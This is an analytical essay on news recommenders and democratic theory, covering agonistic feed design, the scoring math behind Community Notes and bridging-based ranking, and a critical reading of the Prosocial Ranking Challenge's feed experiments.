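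Two things make this worse. Most recommenders belong to commercial services that adjust what each person sees using data the person cannot inspect, so readers cannot easily tell whose interests a recommendation serves. People also get used to technology, and after a while they notice only the articles and become less inclined to question the recommender.

Measuring content cannot settle these matters. Two news apps could show exactly the same lists even if one published its ranking rules, named the editor responsible and had to answer objections, and the other did none of this. Any metric that compares a list with the pool, the reader's history or other readers' lists would give both apps the same score, but an agonist would consider them very different.

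The Flemish broadcaster VRT comes closer to the first app, because its contract sets a goal for its recommender and its regulator reviews the results. But the contract gives power to a government and a regulator. An agonist would also want viewers to be able to dispute the taste score and the six categories behind it.

Sax does not propose a procedure for this. He recognises that permanent criticism of everyone with power could feel paralysing, but replies that critics and operators do not need to reach a conclusion that satisfies them all, which is consistent with agonism. Publishers would still need to know which objections oblige them to change something, because an operator can listen to every critic and change nothing.

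### ANTI, a design for an agonistic news feed

Van Hurne's *ANTI* (2025), short for Agonistic News Topic Interpreter, is a master's thesis in artificial intelligence at Utrecht University and one attempt to turn the theory into a design. News aggregators often try to burst filter bubbles by blending conflicting viewpoints into a single feed, and van Hurne wanted to give readers more help in interpreting them. Amazon's list of Morozov and his opponents has a similar problem, since it puts opposing views together with little help in interpreting them.

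ANTI sorts articles by how they frame an issue and represents the resulting perspectives as "frame personae". Each persona has a profile that puts it in context and offers a few representative articles. A second feature, the substitution article, is meant to give readers of one article another on a similar topic from a different perspective.

Van Hurne used MIND and the Media Frame Corpus, a collection of news articles that people have labelled by frame, to train a classifier and build personas for three cases: abortion, immigration and the Hong Kong protests. The personas separated the perspectives effectively, and the profiles put them in context well. The substitution articles showed promise but need more work, because the system did not yet match articles about the same event well enough.

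That weakness affects the most agonistic part of the design. If someone reads that a new border law will save money and the app offers a report from another year about a refugee camp, the second article is on a different subject and doesn't address the claim. Dattawad and colleagues' frame-based recommender similarly drifted to other topics. Grouping articles into story chains, as the RADio team did to measure fragmentation, might help, although MIND's short abstracts give a program little information for doing this.

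Frames are also an imperfect guide to who opposes whom. One article may argue that immigrants cost taxpayers money and another that they pay more in tax than they receive. Both use an economic frame, so a classifier with broad categories would put them in the same group. An article's frame doesn't determine how readers interpret it, either. Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues (2025), who compare news articles with readers' comments, point out that audiences actively reorganise what they read. The tests of ANTI measured how well it sorts articles. It would take an experiment with readers to learn whether a persona makes an opposing view seem legitimate or reduces it to a stereotype.

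The Hong Kong case raises a further difficulty because adversaries, as Mouffe defines them, share a commitment to liberty and equality. A feed that showed the protesters' perspective beside that of a government that jails its opponents would present their conflict as an ordinary democratic argument, and many of the protesters would deny that it was one.

### Provocation and engagement ranking

Milli and colleagues found in their audit of Twitter that engagement ranking favours angry political content. An agonistic recommender that rewarded provocation might therefore do little except strengthen what platforms already do.

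Consider two posts about immigration. The first calls supporters of open borders traitors. The second is a furious reply from a refugee to a minister's speech. Suppose the first has an engagement score of 1.3 and the second 0.9, and a sentiment program gives both an emotional strength of 0.8. The designer tries

score = engagement + w · strength

The first post leads by 0.4 at every value of w, because the new term adds the same amount to both. If the designer drops engagement and ranks by strength alone, the posts tie. What an agonist needs is a measure of how far a post denies its opponents' right to take part in politics. Call it h, and let it be 0.9 for the first post and 0.1 for the second:

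score = engagement + w · strength − v · h

Now the refugee's reply moves ahead once v exceeds 0.5. The term for provocation contributes nothing to this result, which is due entirely to h.

Milli and colleagues showed that something like h can be built with their tie-break against hostile tweets. But hostility is broader than what Sax wants to exclude. For example, an agonist would keep a post that calls the government's asylum policy a disgrace, even though it is hostile.

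An agonistic feed could also differ from an engagement-ranked one by giving space to groups that attract few clicks and by placing opponents' articles side by side, as ANTI is meant to do. Without these features and some version of h, the two feeds would differ mostly in how they are described. A platform could then call its existing feed agonistic, just as a publisher can keep a click-driven recommender and say it follows the liberal model.

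### Who polices the boundary

Someone has to decide what counts as denying an opponent's legitimacy, and Sax asks who that should be but leaves the question open. Erman and others have criticised Mouffe for not distinguishing clearly between agonism and antagonism, and Mouffe's theory suggests that no definition could be final. She writes in a later essay, *Agonistic democracy and populism*, in the magazine Electra, that any division between "we" and "they" can turn into one between friends and enemies under certain conditions. For example, a slogan that adversaries dismiss in a quiet year might be an incitement in the week of a disputed election.

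A platform would probably use a classifier to find posts that deny their opponents' legitimacy, and even a fairly accurate classifier would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 posts are of this kind, and that the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 posts correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of its flags would be mistakes. It would probably make these mistakes most often on angry posts by people outside the mainstream, which are the posts that agonists wanted to add. Demoting flagged posts instead of removing them would do less damage, but it would still harm the same people.

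Human judges have interests of their own. In Sax's pandemic example, the excluded content attacks people in power, so a government that enforced the rule would be judging its own critics. Platform staff work for a company that profits from attention. A vote among users would let the majority silence marginal groups. Bridging-based ranking, which promotes items that people on opposing sides approve of, does not require anyone to judge individual posts, but its critics object that it suppresses the conflict agonists value.

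Mouffe's view that such limits are political implies that no referee can be neutral. An agonist can ask at most for a referee whom people can identify and challenge. A platform could publish its rule, record each decision on a public page like the one Crawford proposed, and let a panel from rival groups revise the rule at fixed intervals. But someone would first have to choose the groups, and the people with the strongest complaint about the rule would include some it had already shut out. The panel would also have to accept some minimum rule before arguing about the rest, which brings back Knops's objection that adversaries must first agree on something.

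## Bridging-based ranking and the objection that it suppresses conflict

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree. It is one form of bridging, which Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define in *Bridging Systems* as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides" to make room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Any system that directs people's attention can do this to some degree, as can a human facilitator who decides who speaks next.

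Bridging-based ranking picks articles by how both sides react to them, whereas a recommender that simply exposes people to opposing views, for example by adding conservative news to a liberal's feed, picks them by source. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that exposure alone helps, because some research suggests that indiscriminate exposure to opponents can make relations worse. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley, described a more encouraging study in an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* Among people who subscribed to a few news sources from the other side for a month, affective polarization, the gap between their warmth towards their own political side and towards the other, fell by one point. In the US, this gap had been growing by about half a point a year.

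### Multiplying approval rates

Suppose that users fall into two camps of equal size. In the first camp, 95% approve of post A, but only 25% of the second camp do. Post B has the approval of 55% of each camp. Average approval puts A ahead, by 60% to 55%. A bridging formula can multiply the two rates instead:

A: 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24

B: 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30

Now B ranks first. The product is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each camp, both approve. Ranking by the product also stops a large camp from outvoting a small one. If the first camp grew to 80% of users, A's average approval would rise to 81%, but its product would stay the same.

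Polis, software that Taiwan has used for public consultations, applies a similar idea. It sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote on one another's comments, then highlights the comments with the most agreement across groups. Ovadya and Thorburn stress that approval does not have to mean agreement, since a reader can appreciate an opponent's post and still think it wrong.

### How Community Notes scores a note

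The best-studied bridging system is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X displays a note to everyone if its score is high enough. The system ranks notes rather than posts, so it tests the bridging formula but not a bridging feed.

The program predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

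predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It multiplies the rater's position on a single line, f_u, by the note's position, f_n, so it is positive when both are on the same side of zero.

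Nobody labels the raters as left or right. The program adjusts all these numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up near each other on a line. In the US, that line closely follows party politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

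X uses i_n as the note's score. The threshold for display is 0.40, the same as in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik et al., 2022), which describes the system under its original name. The note's position must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass several smaller checks.

Suppose that two notes get average ratings equal to the approval rates of posts A and B. Let the two camps sit at 0.5 and −0.5, and let μ + i_u be 0.1 for everyone. For note A, the program has to solve

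i_n + 0.5 · f_n = 0.95 − 0.1 and i_n − 0.5 · f_n = 0.25 − 0.1

which gives i_n = 0.50 and f_n = 0.70. For note B, i_n is 0.45 and f_n is 0. Both scores pass 0.40, but A's position is outside the limit, so only B appears.

The score i_n therefore differs from the product of the approval rates, and on its own it would rank A first. Its main use is to correct for a one-sided group of raters. If 90% of A's raters came from the friendly camp, A's average rating would rise from 0.60 to 0.88, but i_n would stay at 0.50 because the program would attribute the extra support to viewpoint.

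This calculation leaves out a penalty that stops the program from trusting a handful of ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero:

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average rating after subtracting everything except the note's own helpfulness. Note B, with an r̄ of 0.45, would need 72 ratings to reach 0.40. A note with an r̄ of 0.60 would need only 18. The formula also has an odd side effect. A favourable rating that adds less than 0.40 after the subtraction pulls the average down, so a note just above the threshold can disappear because someone rated it helpful.

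### How well it works and how often notes appear

Published notes seem accurate and effective. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes cut resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But notes are much less effective when they appear late. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a note reduces reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours. According to Laprevotte, notes on X appear an average of 26 hours after the post.

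Most notes never appear. Laprevotte puts the share that X publishes at 9%, and Meta reports 6% for its own version. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share on X had been broadly declining since May 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all the notes up to March 2025 and found that X displayed 12% of those calling a post misleading, rejected 3% and reached no decision on the other 85%.

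Notes about elections did worse than others in all four countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| UK, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. The system can do badly on political claims, as it did during the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, when a false rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. Renée DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), reports that about fifty notes were written to correct the rumour, but none appeared because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could check.

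Some notes go unpublished because they lack ratings, not because raters disagree. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed all the main scorer's tests except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the older notes in this third, 44% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the ratings behind it are stronger than those behind several notes X has already published. Applied to notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and a broad sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. X could therefore publish many more notes without giving up bridging. Effort matters too. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that notes appeared less often on claims that were harder to check.

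A single line may also be too simple to represent disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings with a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second line but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may just have been less helpful. But X's model counts a note as a bridge if it appeals to people on the left and right who all trust health agencies, and not if it appeals to people on the right who disagree about whether to trust them.

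The people who rate notes are unrepresentative of users. A small minority cast a disproportionate share of the ratings, and *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found them much more politically polarized than contributors in general. The platform's rules may also put pressure on raters, because since September 2022 contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after this change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

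Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that raters in the minority were conforming to protect their standing. This is hard to establish because Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and much else changed around the same time. If Alimohammadi and colleagues are right, the platform's incentives produce some of the agreement that the formula detects, and the raters may still disagree in private.

### The case against rewarding agreement

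Austin Clyde, then a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, criticised an early version of Ovadya's proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Tech Policy Press, 2022). Clyde agrees that engagement ranking serves democracy badly, but fears that a system built to maximise a measure of bridging could come to treat disagreement as the problem, soften public debate and silence some views altogether. Clyde asks whether climate advocates should play down alarming news to win wider approval, and argues that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary" for society to progress.

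Clyde also rejects the comparison with citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group discusses an issue for several days with trained moderators. Members leave with opinions that they have thought through and can endorse, whether or not they agree with one another, while users of a bridging feed only receive the results of a calculation.

Inoffensive posts would do well under the product formula. If 90% of each camp like a photo of a cat, it scores 0.81, far more than post B's 0.30. Ovadya and Thorburn list cat videos among the risks of their own proposal. Applying the formula only to political posts would not solve the problem, because "everyone deserves safe streets" would still outscore any specific plan for the police. People would also learn to exploit the ranking. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) gives the example of users who post sarcastic comments with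 mock curiosity because the platform rewards curiosity.

When arguments about changing a policy sink down the feed, a minority that needs to persuade the majority loses its audience, while a group that benefits from the current policy loses little. This effect is less obvious because the formula treats both camps alike. A post that appeals to 95% of a small camp and 25% of a large one gets the same 0.24 as a post with those percentages reversed.

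Minorities are in a worse position when they do not form a camp of their own. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 4% of each camp, and a post insulting the minority appeals to 60% of everyone else and to none of its members. Approval is 57.6% in each camp and the product is 0.33, so the insult outranks post B. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this danger, noting that people on the left and right can share a prejudice. Treating the minority as a third camp would cut the product to zero. But this would give every recognised group a veto, and the platform would have to decide which groups to recognise.

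The platform would also decide which conflicts are healthy, partly by choosing what to measure. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced animosity between partisans but increased their support for political violence, so a company that tracked only animosity would have considered it a success.

Clyde's fear that opposing views would vanish is probably exaggerated for a typical feed. A platform would probably add bridging as one term in its existing ranking score, so popular partisan posts would rank somewhat lower but still appear. Engagement ranking also favours some kinds of conflict over others, and companies chose it without asking the public. These points weaken the objection, but they don't answer the complaint that a bridging formula pushes in the wrong direction.

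### Stray's reply

Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, says the goal should be conflict transformation, an idea from professional peacebuilders. Conflict transformation tries to change how people conduct a conflict rather than end it, which is the aim of conflict resolution. Stray told Hendrix that democracy is an example, because people vote "instead of hitting each other with sticks". On this view, a good argument can leave both people disagreeing as much as before, as long as they understand where they disagree and still respect each other.

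Peacebuilders share some of Clyde's concerns. In slides for a 2023 talk, *Orienting AI Toward Peace*, Stray quotes an account of how some of them distrusted the word "resolution" because they thought it could become a way to get rid of conflict when people were raising legitimate issues. Hendrix similarly objected to Stray that worrying about polarization is misplaced when people of colour face injustice and democracy is eroding. Stray accepted nearly all of this but replied that a democracy needs peace as well as justice. In Stray's view, the aim should be a "just peace" that deals with the underlying injustices, because otherwise the conflict will return.

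Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, want platforms to reduce affective polarization while leaving disagreement about issues alone. They connect this aim to Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies. They reject the suppression of all conflict as "authoritarian pacification", and they don't want platforms to judge which side is right. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field test of alternative ranking algorithms, adopts the same goal.

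Stray's preferred measure of progress is the feeling thermometer, a survey in which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. This measure fits the aim fairly well, because she can warm to her opponents without changing her mind about taxes. But it can mislead. If she becomes disillusioned with her own party and rates it 50, the gap halves to 30, although she likes her opponents no better.

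### Whether the formula matches the aim

Stray's reply answers Clyde well on the aim of bridging-based ranking, but a formula based on approval is harder to defend. Two posts could each appeal to 95% of one camp and 25% of the other, though one calls the government's asylum policy a disgrace and the other calls everyone who supports the policy a traitor. Both would score 0.24. Conflict transformation requires treating them differently, since only the second attacks people for being on the other side. Because the formula measures how divided the approval is, it penalises a sharp dispute about policy as heavily as contempt for opponents.

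Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri support bridging-based ranking, but they concede that its signals "cannot directly tell us" whether a conflict has become more constructive.

Asking users a different question could bring the formula closer to the aim. Stray and his co-authors cite a lab experiment in which people were more willing to click "respect" than "like" on content they disagreed with. Suppose 60% of opponents would click "respect" on the asylum post but only 10% on the post about traitors. If 95% of the friendly camp would click it on both, the products are 0.57 for the asylum post and about 0.10 for the other, so the formula now separates them. Whether bridging suppresses legitimate conflict therefore depends heavily on what counts as approval.

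Community Notes gives some reason to doubt this solution. Its raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is closer to respect than to liking, but notes about the 2024 US election appeared less than half as often as notes in general. Some people will refuse to give an opponent any credit once they know that their click affects what others see.

The objection that bridging suppresses conflict doesn't fit Community Notes very well. When raters split along party lines, X hides the note and leaves the disputed post where it was, so the argument continues and readers don't see the correction. They may also trust the post more, because research that Andreou and Sirivianos cite found that warnings on some false headlines make the unlabelled ones look more accurate. In a feed, the same formula would push down the disputed post itself, which is what Clyde objects to.

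A platform could find out how serious the problem is by testing a bridging feed against outcomes that the formula does not use. Wojcik and colleagues did this for Community Notes, comparing eight algorithms by whether readers still believed misleading tweets and whether they trusted the notes. A platform testing a feed could ask users how they feel about their opponents and whether they support political violence, and check that protest and minority claims still reach people outside the groups that make them. Stray's reply would hold for the formula if hostility fell and those claims still reached outsiders.

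Stray has also proposed building measures of polarization into the ranking objective, though he warns in the published version of his 2021 paper that any metric may do harm once a system optimises for it. For example, a feed scored on the thermometer could improve its score by making people dislike their own party. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that society, not platforms, should decide how to measure conflict. Whoever decides will have to settle whether feeling cooler towards one's own party counts as progress.

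## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Between September 2024 and February 2025, a team led by Jonathan Stray changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of thousands of Americans, mainly to see whether the changes would make them less hostile to their political opponents. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports the results for 9,386 people, whom the team randomly assigned to one of five new rankings or to a control group. The experiment was the first to compare several alternative rankings on several platforms at once.

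Three of the rankings came from a contest. The call for entries in January 2024, also titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, offered $60,000 in prizes, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The team chose the other two itself, and both use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for testing them.

### Five ways to change a feed

Participants installed a Chrome extension on a desktop or laptop computer. When they opened a feed, the extension collected up to 50 posts and sent their text to the team's server, which could reorder the posts, remove some or add others. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so every group had the same delay.

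The two Jigsaw rankings only reordered posts and comments. They use the Perspective API, a program that scores how strongly a text shows traits such as curiosity or insult. Uprank Bridging, which 1,312 people received, sorted items by their average score for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, with 1,400 people, took the same average, B, and subtracted two penalties:

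score = B − ½ · P − ½ · T

P averages the scores for fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T averages toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Moral outrage has little weight, so a refugee's furious reply to a minister would lose only 0.05 points for an outrage score of 0.9. But a gentle post that scores 0.9 for both respect and compassion gains 0.3 points, and the furious reply would miss most of that gain under either ranking.

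The other three rankings brought in posts from elsewhere:

- Challenging Stereotypes (1,391 people) replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that the language model GPT-4o had judged ideologically surprising, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Some replacements instead paired a source the user tended to agree with and a post she probably didn't, or the reverse. The program filtered out outrage bait, very pessimistic posts and strongly partisan ones.
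- Diverse Approval (1,433 people) was the closest to bridging-based ranking. It replaced every post about politics or social issues with one that a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, expected both an average Democrat and an average Republican to find valuable, interesting and engaging. Each post's score was the lower of the two ratings, so strong appeal to one side could not make up for weak appeal to the other. No actual partisans rated the posts, and the team did not systematically check the model's guesses.
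- Add News (1,444 people) removed nothing. It inserted posts from 95 outlets that two rating services consider reliable, up to 15% of a person's daily posts, and matched them to topics the person usually saw. A quarter came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

The control group had 2,729 people. The group sizes add up to 9,709, which apparently includes 323 people who kept the extension but never finished the first survey.

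### A small fall in polarization

The team's polarization index combines how much warmer people feel towards their own party's voters than towards the other's with how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD) compared with the control group. The 95% interval for this drop runs from almost zero to about 0.05 SD.

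The gap between the parties on the 100-point feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40. The team calculates that this would reverse about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. But the result is significant only at the looser 10% level, so the data are also compatible with no change.

About half of the improvement in the index came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Feelings towards opponents improved by 0.025 SD, while feelings towards one's own party worsened by 0.028 SD, and neither change was significant by itself.

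The table shows the separate results, with asterisks marking differences from the control group that are significant at the 5% level. "Experience" is an index of whether people had recently learned something useful or made a meaningful connection on the platforms, and whether they had seen content that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
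|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

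The team concludes that "bridging content" can improve some social outcomes, but its evidence for bridging in particular is weak. Add News, which selects posts by the reliability of the outlet, had the largest effect. Uprank Bridging and Diverse Approval, which rely most directly on bridging, had the smallest effects. However, the differences between the rankings could easily be due to chance, so this table doesn't establish which one works best.

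Polarization fell under all five rankings, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five were compared with the same control group. If that group happened to become a little more polarized for unrelated reasons, all five rankings would look better than they were.

Participants reported a worse experience, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The team suggests that news can be unpleasant, and that these rankings may have replaced posts people valued. The second explanation doesn't fit Add News, which removed no posts, although the posts it inserted pushed others down. The decline was clear among Democrats (about 0.05 SD) and not significant among everyone else.

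The paper reports that social trust, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. It is unclear whether trust increased, because the survey question runs from 0 ("Most people can be trusted") to 100 ("You can't be too careful"), so a higher answer means less trust, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before the analysis.

### What did not change, and how many things the team tested

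The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about how much violence opponents would support. The estimated effect on support for violence was a slight increase of 0.020 SD, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.055 SD. This somewhat eases the concern raised by Ovadya and Thorburn's example of an intervention that reduced animosity but made people more willing to accept violence.

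News knowledge didn't improve either, even among people who received Add News. In the quiz, people had to tell true headlines from altered ones, based on top stories from Google News. Add News chose posts to match each person's existing interests, so someone who followed science or sport may have seen few of the stories in the quiz. Short surveys inside the feeds found no significant effects, but few people answered them.

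*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan that the team registered before the rankings started, lists ten primary outcomes and no correction for testing so many. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one result would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here. The published estimates imply a p-value of about 2% for polarization, which is above this threshold, and about 0.2% for the decline in experience, which is below it. The correction is too strict when outcomes are related, and polarization deserves extra weight because four of the five rankings aimed to reduce it. Even so, the evidence that the rankings made people's experience slightly worse is stronger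 than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

### Time on Facebook, Reddit and X

The paper's subtitle describes less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". In the pooled results, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The team calls these effects small. They are small in absolute terms, but participants spent only around 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browser. The changes are therefore losses of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a gain of 11% on X. Facebook would probably care about a 7% loss, which is more than twice the loss from the chronological feed in its 2018 test after ten days.

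The registered plan was to measure total time across all three platforms. The loss in that total was 0.19 minutes a day, about 2%, and was significant only at the 10% level. The subtitle is defensible for the total and for X, but not for Facebook.

The pooled figures for time also seem to leave out three of the rankings, since they match the team's separate figures for the two Jigsaw rankings almost to the third decimal place. The omission is probably due to the statistical model, which compares people on the same date who are also the same number of days into the treatment period. The model counts the control group's days from early September, when the Jigsaw rankings began. The other three rankings began about a month later, so their users have no matching control users and add nothing to the estimate. A plain average of the five separate results is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X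 and −0.12 on Reddit, which makes the gain on X less than half the reported one.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary of the results, states that the reason time on X went up is unknown. People on the two Jigsaw rankings also took more actions on X, such as liking and sharing, so they weren't just scrolling further in search of something worth reading. The team infers that some platforms could improve their feeds for society without hurting their business. Platforms can't count on this, though, since Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%.

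### Who took part and how much of their feed changed

About 255,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Excluding people who left sooner makes the sample less typical of social media users, but it can't bias the comparison between groups, because everyone's feed stayed unchanged for at least the first two weeks.

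Later losses matter more, because the team can't measure attitude change in people who answered only the first survey. The team received 5,700 responses to the survey just before the election and 3,739 to the one before the inauguration in January. Only 53% of the final sample of 9,386 completed at least one of these, so the polarization result depends on about 5,000 people.

Response rates were almost identical in the treatment and control groups. The team also checked characteristics including initial polarization and found no sign that the new rankings drove away particular sorts of people. This makes serious bias less likely, although people may have differed in ways the surveys missed.

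The experiment lasted six months, but people had seen the new rankings for less time when they answered the surveys. By the January survey, the Jigsaw rankings had run for about four months and the other three for about three months. By the November survey, those three had been changing Facebook feeds for only one to two weeks.

The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones. Half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, while the extension recorded less than nine minutes a day on the three sites. The team argues that changing phone feeds too would produce larger effects. This is plausible, since people would see far more of the new ranking, but the experiment can't show how much larger the effects would be.

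It is also unclear whether the polarization result applies to all three platforms. Among people who had not used X during the first two weeks, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not significant. The estimate for this smaller group is less precise, so the effect may be the same for them, but there is little evidence that changing Facebook and Reddit alone would reduce polarization.

### If a whole platform switched

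The experiment changed what individual participants read, while everyone else kept posting as before. Milli and colleagues point out the same limit in an earlier test on Facebook and Instagram. Stray's team expects the benefits to be stronger if a platform switches all its users to the new ranking. People who become less hostile might share less hostile content, and politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that won them a larger audience.

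Authors might also game the classifier, for instance by inventing personal stories. They had no reason to try this in the experiment because hardly any of their readers had the extension.

If a platform used Diverse Approval for everyone, ordinary users would lose their audience for civic posts in the main feed, a more serious effect that a test on readers can't detect. The algorithm replaced all civic posts there with posts from a chosen list of sources, mostly news media, civil society groups, governors and national legislators. A post about a local protest by an ordinary user would disappear from the main feed, however fair or well argued it was. The experiment changed what individual readers saw, and the team measured how they felt. It had no reason to measure what happened to the people whose posts disappeared.

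Some members of the team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps. It would let people choose or create feeds of this kind on their phones as well, though a feed people choose still differs from one a platform imposes on everyone.

### How the results compare with other experiments

An earlier experiment on X focused more narrowly on hostile political posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day test with 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. The team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship.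 The program flagged posts that had at least four.

After three days without changes, Piccardi and colleagues moved flagged posts far down one group's feed and added more of them to another's. A week later, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The intervals around both estimates come close to zero. Anger and sadness also changed while people read, but not in the survey afterwards. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, though small losses could easily go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

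Stray's team calls its 1.5-point result similar to the 2.1-point result of Piccardi and colleagues, who measured only warmth towards opponents. The 1.5 points also include a drop in warmth towards people's own party. If the thermometer result divides between the two parties in the same proportion as the full index, warmth towards opponents rose by about 0.7 points, a third of the earlier effect. Participants in the earlier study all had feeds with some political content, and they answered the day after a week of treatment. Either difference, or chance, could explain the larger effect.

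By contrast, experiments with Meta during the 2020 election, published in 2023, found no effect on polarization. Academics working with the company gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or reduced posts from like-minded sources. Stray's team thinks the results probably differ because Meta's experiments tested different algorithms. Those experiments changed the order or source of posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted how posts treat the other side. The platform and year could matter as well. In a commentary quoted by EurekAlert!, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

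Switching to a chronological feed may also fail to reverse an algorithm's effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Chronological-feed users who were switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and current events. Users who were switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not move in the opposite direction.

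The algorithm had led people who were new to it to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the null results at Meta, where participants had used the algorithm for years. They can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently.

Neither switch changed affective polarization. X's algorithm moved people's opinions without making them measurably more hostile, so a study that tracks only hostility can miss a political effect. Stray's team did not include policy views among its outcomes, so the published results wouldn't show whether its rankings shifted people to the left or right.

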